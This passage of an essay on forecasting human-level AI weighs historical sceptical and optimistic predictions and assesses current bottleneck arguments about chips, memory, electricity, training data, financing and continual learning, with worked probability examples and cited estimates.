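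Jordan had already said in 2014 that deep learning owed nothing to an understanding of the brain. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), Etzioni, a prominent sceptic, said that GPT-3, an early language model, learned very differently from people. But he asked whether this might be "an alternative route to intelligence", since a Boeing 747 flies without being like a bird. He still thought GPT-3 fell far short of real intelligence, but he left open a possibility that Marcus had bet against.

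### What a failed test is worth

A failed test shows that a machine can't yet do something. To judge from this how far off human-level AI is, one has to assume that the failure is much more likely if such AI is far off than if it is near.

Imagine a reader in 2015 who thinks that human-level AI is either 10 or 40 years off, and finds the two equally likely. She hears that every program has failed a hard conversation test. If AI is 40 years off, failure is almost certain, say 99%. If AI is 10 years off, failure is still very likely, say 95%, because developers have ten more years to improve their programs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, tells her to multiply her old odds by the ratio of these chances:

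new odds = old odds × (0.99 ÷ 0.95) = 1 × 1.04

After one failure, her belief in the 40-year date rises from 50% to 51%. Failures on four unrelated tests would raise it to 54%, but the 2015 tests were related, since similar programs failed them for similar reasons. A pass would have changed her beliefs much more, raising her belief in the 10-year date from 50% to 83%, because on the same numbers a pass has a 5% chance if AI is near and a 1% chance if it is far.

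A machine's failure on a test can be evidence that human-level AI is far off if machines should already pass that test when AI is near. Suppose the chance of failure is 40% if AI is near and 95% if it is far off. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely would raise her belief in the far date to 70% after one failure. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often machines would fail the test ten years before human-level AI. Marcus and Etzioni cited failures without estimating that rate.

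Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, similarly argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that, to experts, not seeing how to build something feels the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These examples suggest that experts can be very pessimistic shortly before success. But Yudkowsky chose them from technologies that did arrive, so they can't show how often such pessimism is wrong, and he grants that people who said "decades" were sometimes right.

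Yudkowsky also once questioned a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said that no program would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, and was right, though programs reached that score only about a year after the two years ended.

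A sceptic could answer that the programs of 2015 were failing badly and showed little sign of improving. A trend is better evidence than a single failure, but only if the scores measure the same thing throughout. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became a study of why the records were unsuitable for that purpose. New versions of a test did not always keep the old scale, testing procedures changed, and many results came from a few sources.

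### Multiplying out a bottleneck argument

Three things must be true for a bottleneck to keep AI from reaching some goal. The premise must be right, there must be no workaround, and the limit must bind before AI gets there. The chance that the whole argument is sound is the product of three chances, each of which assumes that the ones before it came out true:

chance the premise is true × chance no workaround exists × chance the limit binds before the goal

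A reader in 2016 might have been 90% sure that transistors would soon stop shrinking. If she could think of four workarounds and gave each an independent 30% chance of being good enough, the chance that all four would fail was 0.7⁴, or 24%. If she had no idea whether the limit would take hold before human-level AI, she might have put that at 50%. Multiplying the three gives the conclusion a probability of 0.9 × 0.24 × 0.5, or 11%. These numbers are illustrations too, but they show how someone can be nearly certain of a premise and still have little reason to accept the conclusion. Complete certainty about transistors would raise the result only to 12%, while ruling out one workaround would raise it to 15%.

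A good bottleneck argument can hold up when examined this way. In Brooks's argument about robot hands, the known workaround solves only part of the problem, and nobody has a large dataset of touch for machines to learn from. If a reader puts each of the three probabilities at 90%, their product is about 73%.

### An essay that picked the right ingredient

These mistakes are easy to see in 2026, so it is fairer to ask whether anyone reasoned better with what people knew then. Around the end of 2015, Edge, the website that had published Marcus's essay, published *Datasets Over Algorithms* by the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross. He suggested that good training data, more than new algorithms, had determined how fast AI advanced. For six famous advances, he looked up how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time.

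| Advance | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | 17 years | Less than a year |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| Google's GoogLeNet recognises objects in photographs, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
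| DeepMind's program learns 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |
| Average | 18 years | Less than 3 years |

He concluded that researchers might already have the algorithms and hardware they needed. With the right data, machines might within a few years write long creative works as well as people do, complete standard exams or even pass the Turing test.

His premise was weaker than it looks in the table, which lists six successes and omits every dataset that led to nothing. He also dated each algorithm from its first publication but allowed datasets to be dated from their latest update. Wikipedia, one of Watson's sources, was ten years old in 2011, but he dated it from a version updated in 2010. The choice of starting point can greatly change the measured delay. GPT-3 came out in 2020, three years after the transformer but 34 years after the paper that popularized backpropagation.

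Wissner-Gross's reasoning about data held up better than the sceptics' reasoning, though it was only partly right. Language models did learn from enormous stores of text, and they passed exams and, after about nine years, short Turing tests. But the algorithms and hardware of 2015 were not enough. The transformer did not appear until 2017, and at the growth rate Epoch AI reports, training compute rose about 600,000-fold between 2016 and 2025. Wissner-Gross put too much weight on data alone, as Markoff did with transistors. To his credit, he called his idea a hypothesis and chose an input that Marcus had doubted would help much.

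### The optimists' record

Sceptics were right that optimistic forecasts had often failed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI made since 1950. The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to be interesting but late enough that few people will check it during the forecaster's career. The 15 forecasts whose dates had passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also criticised optimists who expected AI as soon as computers matched the brain's processing power. That argument works only if AI needs no new ideas, and many who made it never showed this.

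One of the paper's main findings, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet, which recorded how each person had arrived at a date and not whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil, Brooks and Schmidhuber were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala accepted this in his own post, also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and noted that Grace could find the error because he and Armstrong had published their data. When Armstrong sorted the forecasts properly, researchers working on general AI put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of cases, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

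Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the history for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, and found that the worst hype came between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial jobs. The long history of broken promises that Markoff cited therefore came largely from one generation, at least for human-level AI. Some of the famous promises may also never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

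In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32% in 20 to 50 years. The last of those dates passed in 2022, so nearly 60% of the respondents' forecasts were too early.

Muehlhauser also found sceptics from that period whose views have held up. One was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 critique of the AI methods then in use he judged largely correct. Another was Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1961 Shannon said that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a job that anyone could easily describe. That is a fair description of a large neural network. Two years later he correctly predicted that, without a breakthrough in brain science, simulated networks of neurons would produce no spectacular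 results "within the next decade or two".

Muehlhauser is careful about hindsight. He guesses that he might have joined the optimists if he had studied the subject for fewer than 15 hours in those years, but would probably have agreed with Shannon after more than 40.

### Why a bad argument for "far" is no argument for "near"

When an argument fails, it makes sense to go back to what one would have believed without it. Suppose the reader who gave the argument from chips an 11% chance of being sound would otherwise have put the chance that human-level AI was more than 25 years away at 60%. If a sound argument would make her certain of it, her overall figure is 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.6, or 64%. If she then learns only that the argument was unsound, she should go back to 60% and has no reason to drop to 10%.

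The workaround may itself be evidence that AI will come sooner. A huge increase in computing, for example, is such evidence, but it would be just as strong if nobody had ever written about the limits of transistors. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who think AI is bound to transform society also have a heavy burden of argument, because they rely on contestable assumptions about how technology develops over the long term.

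Being right about recent progress does not settle the longer-term questions either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 169 people who made predictions in 2022. On four tests of AI, superforecasters (people with strong records on general questions) gave an average chance of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved, and subject experts gave 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the real amount, and the experts' was 60 times. The people who did best on short-term questions had no distinctive view of long-term risks, including those from AI.

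### Etzioni's warning signs

People are less likely to fool themselves if they say in advance what would change their minds. Etzioni did this in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020. He called the signs he would look for canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. A critic's post, *Response to Oren Etzioni*, reprints the article with comments.

| Sign | What Etzioni had in mind | Position in December 2026 |
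| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines that frame their own learning problems | Deciding what to learn, collecting and labelling the data, and using feedback | Partly |
| Self-driving cars | Driving at a human level, including in unusual situations | Partly |
| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, considering complications and consulting other doctors, across a wide range of cases | Partly |
| A limited Turing test | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Yes, by 2023 |

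Etzioni found the first sign the most interesting. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI released a system that proposed machine-learning experiments, wrote and ran the code, and drafted a paper, but people had set the area of research. When METR asked much newer models to design evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Driverless taxis carry passengers but still need remote human help. Google researchers reported in 2025 that their system AMIE made more accurate diagnoses than primary-care doctors, but the test used typed consultations with actors playing patients, which cover only part of a doctor's work.

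Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that any sign of approaching human-level AI would be open to dispute, and three of these four are. Etzioni also tested one of them badly, by using Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, a consumer product, instead of a research system. To show that machines could not work out what "it" meant, he told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa had no answer, but a research system had already reached 90% on sentences of this kind in November 2019.

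He also got the order wrong. He expected a pass on the full Turing test to come after the other signs, because he thought it would mean that human-level AI had already arrived. He did have a demanding test in mind, and told Stanford HAI he would start by giving the machine the whole SAT, the American college entrance exam, with essays. GPT-4 did well on the SAT's multiple-choice sections in 2023, when driverless taxis were still running in only a few cities.

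The larger problem is that he inferred too much from the absence of the signs. He said in the same conversation that without them, human-level AI was "Decades, maybe even centuries out." Their absence was weak evidence, because AI doctors would probably not have existed in 2020 even if human-level AI had been only ten years away. He also promised "ample time" to prepare once a sign appeared. His critic replied that the signs he had chosen were so demanding that human-level AI would probably follow soon after them.

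Other researchers have tried to make such lists more rigorous. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed asking experts to map which milestones depend on which, to show where each sign falls on the way to the goal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to choose their triggers for action in advance. Two of its examples are AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI largely automating more than half of AI research. These are easier to check than "AI doctors". Still, Etzioni gave his readers a way to test his view, which Markoff did not.

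### Five questions for any bottleneck argument

1. What quantity does the bottleneck limit, and what else could increase it?
2. Which other routes lead to the same goal, and is anyone spending serious money on them?
3. How much further can AI go before the limit binds, and would that be far enough?
4. If human-level AI were only a few years away, how likely is it that we would see the same obstacle or the same failed test today?
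5. What result, by what date, would persuade the person making the argument that it was wrong?

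## Today's arguments from chips, power, data and money

People still argue that AI will soon reach a physical or financial limit, but they now usually cite memory, electricity, training text or money rather than the size of transistors. The best of these arguments give numbers and dates, so readers can check when each limit would take effect and what would get around it.

### Have chips run out of improvements?

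Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for methods that let large models run on less precise numbers, gave the strongest recent version of the argument from chips in December 2025 (Dettmers, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*). A chip has to move numbers to the place where it calculates with them. Smaller transistors make calculating much more efficient but help less with moving data, which becomes much less efficient as the distance grows. Designers already give most of a chip's area to memory. They could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but these would sit idle until data reached them.

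Dettmers claims that performance per dollar peaked in about 2018. After that, he says, manufacturers added features that each gave a one-time gain, such as shorter number formats and faster memory. His own research on number formats convinced him that any further change to them would involve a trade-off. He expected the gains from arranging chips better in racks to run out in 2026 or 2027, and concluded that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

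Dettmers's argument is much better than Markoff's because he goes through the workarounds and explains why he thinks each is used up. But his premise is only partly true. The chips that companies bought in 2025 delivered 91% more computing per dollar than those they bought in 2024, by Epoch AI's measure, which excludes gains from shorter number formats. That increase is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018.

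The date has some support. Computing per dollar rose 37-fold between 2016 and 2025, but much of that gain came in 2017 with Nvidia's V100, which was six times as fast as its predecessor. If the two chips cost about the same, computing per dollar grew only another sixfold over the following eight years, or roughly 25% a year. These figures also use peak speeds, which ignore the time a chip spends waiting for memory.

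Dettmers's premise about chips is stronger than the inference he draws from it. He thinks better GPUs used to cancel out the rising cost of scaling, so developers paid roughly steady amounts for steady progress. But most of the growth in training compute since 2020 came from higher spending. Developers' bills have risen exponentially all along, and better chips only slowed the rise a little. An end to chip improvements would matter mainly because developers would run out of money sooner.

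Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied to the hardware argument within a week. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that chips running models for users often use less than 10%. Fu also pointed out that the models of 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect the newest chips.

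Fu is right that there is room for improvement, but not very much. Raising use from 20% to 100%, which nobody can do, would multiply useful computing by five, and training compute has recently grown that much every year. If Dettmers is right about memory, low use of the arithmetic circuits is also to be expected. Together AI has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells computing services that depend on software like Fu's.

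By December 2026, the first of Dettmers's two years had passed without a plateau. The best score on Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many tests, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training had improved by 6 points a year. The steady rise fits Dettmers's rule that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources, but the jump from 6 to 14 points a year fits it less well because it came with a new training method.

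### Memory and packaging

AI chips use stacked memory, called high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC joins to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling found that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited the supply of chips more than processor production did. The two million H100s expected that year needed only about 5% of the capacity of the manufacturing process used for their processors.

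Memory is still scarce. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Venkat Somala reports that memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said in a note that only three large suppliers remain and that the shortage has given them unprecedented power over prices, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

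So the premise is true, and buyers already pay more and wait longer because of the limit. But the limit is on how fast supply can grow, and manufacturers can raise that rate. They have switched production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC planned to more than double its packaging capacity during 2024.

The limit also allows a great deal of AI. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, each using one of the best models. The higher figure is about the size of the American labour force. If such agents could do most people's work, they could change the economy despite a memory shortage.

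### Epoch AI's four ceilings for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI published its study of whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That growth would mean a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, which is similar to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch's researchers estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030, in operations |
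| --- | --- |
| Electricity, for a US network of data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The last limit is that training has to happen in sequence. A network learns from one batch of data after another, and each batch has to pass through every layer in turn. Signals between chips take time, so beyond a certain point adding more chips doesn't make a training run finish sooner. This limit was too distant to matter before 2030.

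The researchers expected electricity to be the first limit and chips the second, but judged that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations was likely to be possible. They left open whether anyone would pay for it. Epoch AI's 2025 report, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, again concluded that scaling would probably continue through 2030. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in that conclusion, commissioned the report.

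Chip sales are ahead of the pace the study required. A run on that scale would need almost 20 million H100s or equivalent chips. The researchers assumed that one company could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need about 100 million by 2030. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. If that total grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it will pass 100 million before the end of 2027.

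### Electricity and building sites

A calculation by Epoch AI illustrates the argument from electricity. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each H100 needed about 1,700 watts, so the whole cluster needed 27 megawatts.

1. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times as large.
2. By 2030, chips should do four times as much work per watt, and 8-bit numbers should double that.
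3. Longer runs spread the work over about three times as many days.
4. These savings multiply to 24, so the run needs about 200 times as much power (5,000 ÷ 24), or roughly 6 gigawatts.

Six gigawatts is more than the largest American nuclear plant produces. The US had about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so it could supply that much in principle, but getting it to one place in time is difficult. A new transmission line takes about ten years, new power plants were waiting about five years to connect to the grid, and a large transformer could take two years to arrive.

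Developers can get around much of the limit on power by paying more, either to build gas plants beside their data centres or to divide a training run among several regions. Epoch AI estimated that building all the power plants for a training run in 2030 would add about 40% to the cost of its GPUs, which is a large expense but would not stop a company that can afford the GPUs.

Progress since 2024 has been better than the study's cautious forecasts. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Axel Campos and Ben Cottier report that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites are now approaching one gigawatt, and if the doubling continues at that rate, one site would reach 6 gigawatts around the start of 2029. Builders need about 2.1 years to bring a site to one gigawatt, according to Epoch AI, which tracks construction through satellite images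 and permits.

Companies' plans point to somewhat slower growth. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site on its list for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s, about 2.5 times as much as today's largest, which works out to doubling about every 11 months. But plans can change in either direction. In June, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July, and by November its estimate was 1.5 million.

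Local opposition is a newer obstacle. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry lost almost all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) gives the opponents' reasons, including electricity bills, water and air pollution. Only Harwood, North Dakota, sided with the industry.

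A town can stop a project, but the developer can look for another town or another country. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates, for example, should have the equivalent of two million H100s by 2028. Moving will get harder if the opposition spreads to state legislatures or Congress. Since a large site takes about two years to build, restrictions passed in 2026 will mostly affect the computing power available from 2029.

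The record of the 2010s considerably weakens the argument from electricity, because engineers and investors have again found ways around a real constraint. The two cases differ in one respect, however, because a developer in 2016 could buy more chips without permission, while a gigawatt site needs permits, a grid connection and the neighbours' acceptance.

### Running out of text

The Web's supply of text is finite. In 2024 the largest known training sets contained about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the Web held about 500 trillion tokens, excluding duplicates, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion if private text is included. It expected the Web to grow by only about 50% by 2030.

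Training works best when developers increase the model and its data in proportion. With about 30 times as much text, they can train a model 30 times as large, which takes 30 × 30 = 900 times as much computing. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will reach that level in about five years, and developers would run short of text around 2029. Pictures, video and sound might triple the supply, though nobody knows how much they would help a model reason.

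The more important workaround is to have models produce their own training data, which works when checking an answer is easier than finding one. Epoch AI estimated, very tentatively, that this would roughly double the computing needed for a training run. DeepMind had earlier used about 100 times as much computing to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero as to train the network.

*My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) gives a good example of such a workaround from Dettmers's own team, which trained a programming model with only 32 GPUs at first. The team picked a function in working software and told a larger model, falsely, that there was a bug somewhere near it. The model found other things to improve, such as a missing check or an inaccurate comment. As a rough test, the team compared each change with a second attempt at it and kept the examples where the two overlapped enough. A codebase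 with a thousand functions could therefore yield a great many training examples. On a company's private code, the small model could match or beat the larger one that had generated its training examples.

Developers now use some of their research computing to generate data. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generated data and other research.

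Models that learn too much from other models' output can get worse, and imperfect checks let errors through. Training on checked model output works best in mathematics and programming, the fields where AI has improved most. The 2010s argument about data failed because developers could copy the Web, but that was a one-time gain. There is a reasonable case that AI will slow down in fields where answers are hard to check, but a general halt for lack of text looks unlikely.

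### Money, and the main difference from 2016

In the 2010s, the largest workaround for slowing transistor progress was to spend more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to chart the record cost of a training run, which rose from less than $1 million in 2016 to hundreds of millions by July 2026. Companies could raise their spending a thousandfold without much trouble, since a thousand times the 2016 record was at most about 1% of the $90 billion in revenue that Google's parent company earned in 2016.

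Suppose the most expensive run of 2026 cost $500 million. The table shows what happens if the cost keeps growing 3.5-fold a year and if it only doubles each year.

| Year | Growing 3.5-fold a year | Doubling every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2028 | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| 2030 | $75 billion | $8 billion |
| 2032 | $920 billion | $32 billion |
| 2036 | $138 trillion | $512 billion |

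The second column is there because the faster trend may already have ended. Poleg finds that the record cost has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, roughly doubling each year. At 3.5 times a year, it would have grown more than 60-fold. But developers now disclose little about their largest runs, so Epoch AI's database may be missing the most expensive ones.

On the faster trend, a run in 2030 would cost $75 billion. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May 2026 and OpenAI's at about $50 billion in November, so the run would cost about three-quarters of their combined annual revenue. That cost would be less than 0.1% of the world's annual output of about $120 trillion. By 2036 a run would cost more than the world now produces in a year, so the trend has to end before then.

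These figures also leave out most of the cost. Epoch AI counts only the energy used and the wear on the hardware during the run, but a developer has to buy or rent the machines for much longer. If final runs remain a tenth of a company's research computing, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the company would need $750 billion for research computing in 2030, over seven times the two companies' combined revenue today.

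Josh You of Epoch AI has made the best case that money will slow AI down. The world's spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry because they have had only a small part of its computing power, an estimated 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computers at the end of 2025. If they begin with 20% and their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the whole industry.

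You calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require total spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. If chips improve by 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold annually, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, or a sixth of the world's present output. He concludes that the growth in computing "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

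He does allow that AI could pay for its own expansion if it speeds up economic growth. The 2024 study put the world's total pay for labour at about $60 trillion a year, so investors who expected AI to do even a modest part of that work might invest trillions. But this requires AI to become very capable first, and the money has to last until then.

### Can the companies raise it?

The big technology companies have so far paid for most data centres out of their own earnings, but they can't do so for much longer. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations was growing by only 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had almost reached that point in the spring. Its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was $1.2 billion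 over twelve months, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026).

Investors have made up the difference. By June the same five companies had raised $255 billion by selling shares and bonds, more than twice what they raised in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

Campbell Hutcheson argues in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that financing won't be the immediate limit on compute. He traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a programme of data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced it when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Most of the lenders wanted protection, so Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest,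 while investors who lent another $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise asked for 8.5%.

Hutcheson shows that a fast-growing company can borrow far more than it earns. If demand is lower than expected, suppliers that guarantee their customers' debt lose money too. Broadcom profits when Anthropic orders more chips, so its willingness to guarantee the debt is weaker evidence than a loan from a bank that doesn't sell chips.

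Shareholders became more nervous in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value during October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares, at a time when they need more of it.

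Revenue growth has been mixed. Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026. OpenAI's has roughly doubled since February, but Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that it hardly changed in October and November. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Its costs are also growing, and it lost more in the third quarter than the $10 billion it took in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

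The record of the 2010s does little to weaken the argument from money. Past sceptics were wrong largely because they left money out of their arguments, so their failure is not evidence of what happens when it becomes scarce. Money is also harder to replace than transistors were, because most workarounds, including power plants, memory factories and generated data, cost money.

### Slower growth in computing, and cheaper ability

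Growth in computing has already slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush to buy them, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers were still speeding up. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Somala and You estimate that the computing power of the Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

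The slowdown came despite strong demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that in April, paying users of Anthropic's models ran into usage limits and outages because the company did not have enough servers. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of the year. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for models' output was growing much faster than supply.

A given level of ability has kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the price falls about 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, a model that scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost four hundredths of a cent a question, a drop of about 750-fold and much faster than the average. Reaching an old score more cheaply doesn't by itself produce a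 higher one, but it frees computers for other work, including the experiments and generated data that go into the next model.

The stock of AI computing would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. Suppose that the world's stock has just tripled in a year, from 1 unit to 3, and that spending then stays flat while chips keep improving by 49% a year and none wear out. The same money buys about 3 more units in the first year, 4.4 in the second and 6.6 in the third. After three years the stock reaches 17 units, nearly six times the 3 units at the start of the period. If it had kept tripling each year, it would have grown 27-fold.

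If that is roughly how the limit takes hold, the leading developers' computing power would grow much more slowly from about 2028 or 2030, depending on how quickly they use up their room to grow and how long investors stay willing to fund them. You expects no sudden halt in progress at that point, because companies can keep doing research and training new models on the computers they have. Anyone who argues that money will keep human-level AI decades away therefore also has to assume that a few more years of fast growth, followed by slower growth, won't be enough to reach it.

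## Today's arguments from missing abilities

Other skeptics today argue that AI systems lack some essential ability that more chips and money won't supply. Their arguments grew out of Marcus's 2015 bet that AI would have to wait for a better understanding of the human mind, and out of the tests that machines failed around the same time.

Such an argument usually combines the claims that AI lacks an ability, that developers can't add it soon, and that AI can't get much further without it. The first claim is the premise, and the other two link it to the conclusion that advanced AI is far off.

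### Learning on the job

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that the main ability language models lack is continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing what his audience liked, but the models retained nothing about his preferences from one session to the next. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and leaving written advice for the next one.

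Developers adjust a model's weights during training and freeze them before release. If they kept adjusting the weights, new lessons could overwrite old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces to research from 1989. Because its weights are frozen, a released model can learn only from its context, meaning the conversation so far and any notes the software feeds back to it.

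Patel gave even odds that AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and the same odds that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and human-level learning to take another 5 to 10 years. He is hardly a sceptic by the standards of 2016. He thinks that once models can learn on the job, their copies will pool what they learn and change the world quickly.

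Researchers have since measured the gap. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice on the same series of tasks, once with its earlier experience and once without. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement it had achieved:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has achieved 15 of the 60 points of possible improvement, a gain of 25%. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels, so remembering what they mean saves time. Some of the labels change halfway through. The best system, with a gain of 25.4%, simply kept the whole history in its context. It did better than purpose-built memory systems, one of which cost twice as much to run. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after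 feedback. Asawa and colleagues did not test methods that change a model's weights.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents a series of machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through, agents that remembered earlier problems led those that started afresh by 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Experience sped up early progress but did not reliably improve the final results. Half an hour is short, though, and the lessons Patel had in mind build up over months.

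*Continual Learning Exam* contains 120 series of five professional assignments, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. Even with feedback and a second try, the best system passed only 47.7% of all the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would get similar results, passing about 46% of the assignments and finishing about 24% of the series. So the best system probably passed most of the assignments it attempted. There is little sign that it improved from one assignment to the next, though harder later assignments could have hidden any improvement.

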